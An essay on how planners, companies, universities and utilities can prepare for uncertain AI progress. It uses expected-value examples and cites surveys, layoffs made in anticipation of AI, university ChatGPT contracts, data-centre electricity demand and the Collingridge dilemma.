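Take a loss of 100 that has a 90% chance of happening. Adaptation costs 10 and reduces the loss by 30%, so on average it saves

0.9 × 30 = 27.

Prevention also costs 10, and each percentage point it takes off the chance saves 1 on average. If there is money for only one, prevention is better when it lowers the chance by more than 27 percentage points.

If there is money for both, prevention doesn't have to work as well to be worth buying. Adaptation has already reduced the loss to 70, so each percentage point that prevention takes off the chance of that loss saves 0.7, and prevention pays for itself at just over 14 points. A planner who expects it to lower the chance by 20 points should therefore buy both.

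A planner who hears that nothing can lower the risk will spend nothing on prevention and see no reason to study whether it works. But a study can be worth paying for even if prevention probably won't work. Suppose prevention costs 10 and has a one-in-four chance of lowering the risk by 50 percentage points, and otherwise does nothing. With adaptation in place, a 50-point reduction would save 35, so prevention would save 8.75 on average, less than it costs. A study that settled whether prevention works would still be worth up to 6.25, because a quarter of the time it would lead the planner to spend 10 and save 35, a net gain of 25.

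### Retraining and other help for workers

The Chicago Fed survey asked respondents about six economic policies as well as growth. The table gives the share of each group who wanted the government to adopt each policy with at most minor changes.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers in industries at high risk of automation | 71.8% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
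| Larger and longer unemployment benefits for them | 62.3% | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| Large federal spending to speed up AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| A federal job for any adult who wants one | 13.7% | 34.6% | 57.1% |

The public was about four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, although the two groups made similar economic forecasts. Economists mostly preferred narrower help. They expected the job guarantee to bring more people into the labour force than any of the other policies, so they must have opposed it for other reasons.

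Four of the six policies help people adapt, one would speed AI up, and the electricity tax might slow it slightly. Karger and colleagues were studying economic policy and had no particular reason to ask about a ban, but because they did not ask, their results cannot show whether economists prefer adaptation to prevention.

Adaptation can work in ordinary times. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive of an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The programme shortened unemployment by more than three months on average and raised workers' total earnings by over $18,000.

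The survey's experts expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. They attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. The median economist thought the retraining programme would raise that share by one percentage point by 2030 if progress was rapid. Some economists doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI improved.

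### Hiring and firing in anticipation

*Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) uses a survey of executives to argue that companies are cutting staff because of what AI might soon do. According to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, the survey found that 60% of organisations had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. Such cuts, made or planned, were thirty times as common as cuts resulting from AI already in use.

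Other surveys find much smaller effects. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. Even so, 39% now expect one in the coming year. If the same proportion of these expectations come true, about 17% of organisations will cut jobs.

Executives may also blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, which the research firm Forrester calls "AI-washing". Fortune (2026) says 14,000 job cuts at Amazon were apparently meant to trim bureaucracy rather than being a direct result of automation. S&P Global found that 83% of companies in a large international share index had fewer staff in January 2026 than a year earlier, a fall too widespread for AI alone to explain.

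The evidence on young workers is similarly hard to interpret. Karger and colleagues cite an American study in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI. We would expect this if companies had stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, but also if the decline had nothing to do with AI.

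Companies that cut jobs early have often been disappointed. In a Gartner survey of 350 executives at large companies, 80% reported workforce reductions, but these did not correlate with higher returns (reported in Angelo, 2026). Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) found that layoffs turn the remaining employees against AI, and that employees' attitude to AI is one of the strongest predictors of whether it makes a company more productive. In a Careerminds survey cited by HCAMag, more than a third of employers had rehired for over half of the jobs they cut.

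A company can reverse a layoff within months, but it can't quickly make up for experienced staff it never trained. If it stops hiring beginners in 2026, it will have few people with five years' experience in 2031, and it may then depend on AI for work that needs such experience, even if the AI is mediocre.

### Universities and schools

Universities have good evidence that students will use AI whatever the rules are. Britain's university standards agency indicated in 2024 that blanket bans were neither effective nor enforceable, according to *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026). *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025) cites a finding that none of the top 100 American universities had banned it. But a university does not have to buy chatbots for its students just because it cannot stop their use. In *The Myth of Inevitable AI*, Furze quotes the educator Marc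 Watkins, who calls generative AI "unavoidable, not inevitable".

The California State University system made the largest purchase, paying OpenAI $17 million in 2025 for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. It did not invite competing bids. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports that an internal document called the partnership "a huge branding" opportunity. Officials also argued that students need to know AI for their careers and that those who can't afford more than the free version are at a disadvantage.

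In May 2026 Cal State renewed its OpenAI contract for three years at $13 million a year, while facing $144 million in budget cuts (EdSource's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI*). The contract costs about $24 a year for each of the system's 470,000 students and 63,000 staff. Only about 47% had activated their accounts, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026), so each active account costs about $52 a year, which is still cheap compared with an individual subscription.

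More than 94,000 students and employees answered a Cal State survey in the autumn of 2025. About 64% of students said AI had helped their learning, but 65% doubted it was benefiting education overall. Of the 84% who used ChatGPT, only about a quarter used the version Cal State had bought. The Almanac reports that 67% of students felt their professors did not teach them to use AI effectively. Cal State bought access faster than it prepared its teachers, over 70% of whom wanted formal training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses* (2026).

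The survey did not ask whether the contract was a good idea. Martha Kenney, a professor who helped write a petition against the contract, told NPR that refusing the technology "needs to be a position that's on the table." Cal State replied that an advisory committee of students, faculty and staff had unanimously recommended renewing it.

Buying early may also have been expensive. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the University of California agreed in November 2026 to provide ChatGPT Edu to all its students and faculty for $1.2 million. UC has well over half as many students as Cal State. The two contracts may differ in length and features, but the price gap is very large.

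The University of Colorado took a more cautious approach. In *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement*, Stevens (2026) wrote that "choosing not to engage would not shield us from these changes", an argument that could justify almost any purchase. Her more specific reason was that more than 28,000 people already had ChatGPT accounts under university email addresses, often without the privacy protections of the university's version. The contract costs about $2 million in its first year, comes up for renewal annually and doesn't require anyone to use AI. Stevens acknowledged that the university had not consulted faculty, staff and students broadly before signing it.

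The University of Maryland tested its AI study assistant before offering it to everyone. In autumn 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 2,379 students, described in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). Only about 15% of the students who had access used the assistant, and access slightly lowered grades. Maryland has held back the wider release. The students could also use other AI tools, so the trial measured the value of adding this one, not the value of AI in general. Because they had those other tools, they probably lost little by waiting.

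Schools have had a similar problem with low use. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They concluded that the main obstacle was getting students to use the tutor rather than giving them access. But AI can help when a school builds it into teaching that already holds students' attention. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes two randomised trials in which adding AI to live, chat-based maths tutoring improved results. In one, a human tutor reviewed the AI's replies.

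### Power plants and electricity bills

Electricity companies have to plan for AI years before they know how much power it will need. The median economist in the Chicago Fed survey expected AI to use 4% of American electricity in 2030, up from about 1% in 2024. A quarter of the economists expected 2% or less, and another quarter 8% or more.

Developers' plans are far larger than any of these forecasts. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned data centre capacity faced new risk after the November midterm elections. Running constantly, this capacity would use roughly 40% of the electricity the United States now consumes. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expected AI to use only 15% of the country's electricity in 2050. Data centres don't always run at full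 power, and developers often propose the same project in several places, so a utility that treated every proposal as certain would build far too much.

If a utility built too much capacity for data centres, its other customers could have to pay for the excess. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, which works out to $100 per megawatt-hour. It expects data centres to buy another 5 million, and spends $400 million a year on new plants and power lines to supply them. All customers pay the same rate.

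| Expected new demand that arrives | Fixed cost per megawatt-hour | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All | $93 | −7% |
| Half | $112 | +12% |
| None | $140 | +40% |

Data centres can therefore make electricity cheaper for everyone else if they arrive as expected, and more expensive if they don't. A report by the consultancy Brattle Group, discussed in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* (Roberts, 2026), estimates that a large new customer can cut other customers' rates by up to 6% or raise them by up to 9%. Most of the difference depends on regulators, who can, for instance, require a data centre to pay a minimum bill whether or not it uses the power. In this example, a minimum bill covering 80% of the new costs would limit the worst increase to 8%, provided the data centre's owner stayed solvent. Regulators could also make the utility's shareholders absorb the loss.

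Some developers avoid the grid. Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt data centre in West Texas that will run on its own gas plants, according to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026). If demand falls short, households won't have to pay for Amazon's idle plants. But *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills* (Rissman and Gimon, 2026) argues that such projects will still increase everyone's energy costs, and extra demand for gas does tend to raise its price. Pomerantz would rather offer data centres faster connections to the grid in exchange for terms that benefit all customers.

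Planners can also limit the damage from a wrong forecast by keeping their options open. Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg, in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*, recommend planning ahead for the whole electricity system, which they say can lower costs and preserve flexibility. For example, a utility might build the first of three plants now and order the others only once data centres have signed contracts. It would pay more per plant if the demand arrived, but would spend much less in total if it didn't.

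### Choosing before commitments harden

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why societies often regulate technology at the wrong time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

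Langdon Winner argued in an essay the same year, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, that people have the widest choice when they first introduce a technology, and that equipment, investment and habit then fix their early decisions. A gas plant that may run for forty years is a much longer commitment than a chatbot contract that a university can let expire after three. A utility that has built plants for data centres also has a reason to want more data centres, since a slowdown would leave it with plants it cannot pay for.

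Believing that AI is inevitable makes the dilemma worse, because it leaves people no reason to act early, when change is easy. Later they can point to the power plants, contracts and lack of junior staff as proof that nobody could have changed course. The dilemma is also a problem for people who want to prevent advanced AI, because they have to act when the evidence of harm is weakest and could block something very useful.

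Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That flexibility can be worth paying for. If a university signs a three-year contract at $13 million a year and thinks there is a 30% chance it will want to leave after the first year, the right to leave is worth up to 30% of the remaining $26 million, or $7.8 million.

Societies sometimes reverse widespread habits. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, in ThePrint's *AI dominance is not inevitable. The argument is both misleading and exaggerated* (2026), gives the example of smartphones, which seemed unavoidable until American school districts began banning them to protect students' attention and mental health. Children still own phones, so the bans show only that people can restrict where they use a technology. The bans came after about fifteen years of use, as Collingridge would have expected.

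### The costs of dismissing AI as hype

Someone who dismisses AI as hype can make the opposite mistake and prepare too little. In the example of a possible loss of 100, adaptation costs 10 and saves 30 if the loss happens, so it is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss is above one in three. A sceptic who puts that chance at 40% should buy it, as should someone who thinks the loss is certain.

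Dismissing the danger is also the worse mistake in this example. A planner who dismisses it and does nothing gives up a net gain of 17 if the true chance is 90%, while one who adapts when the true chance is only 10% loses 7. Different numbers could reverse this result, but forecasters with no stake in AI have already badly underestimated its progress, so planners should take early arrival seriously.

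Universities had little warning when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *From Novelty to Normalisation* describes British universities' first reactions as ranging from prohibition to cautious openness, and the universities did not generally move towards guidance and integration until 2024. Until then, many students had to work out for themselves what they were allowed to do. Teachers who expected AI to keep improving had a good reason to redesign their assignments early. At Cal State, Jennifer Trainor has her students brainstorm and draft by hand in class, then lets them edit with AI if they reflect critically on its changes. This preparation is useful whether or not anyone can stop AI.

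Governments may have less time to adapt if AI suddenly starts replacing workers. Economists in the Chicago Fed survey gave rapid progress a 14% chance. At those odds, a programme that helps only if progress is rapid is worth funding if it would then save more than about seven times its cost. Yet the median economist saw only a 10% chance that the United States would adopt the retraining programme by the end of 2026, and some respondents thought the government would not act until AI had caused more disruption.

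Legislatures can prepare without betting on a forecast by passing laws now that take effect only if needed. Congress could, for instance, pass a law that automatically extends unemployment benefits once joblessness in the occupations most exposed to AI passes a set level. The law would cost very little if the disruption never came, and legislators could agree to it without settling whether advanced AI is inevitable.
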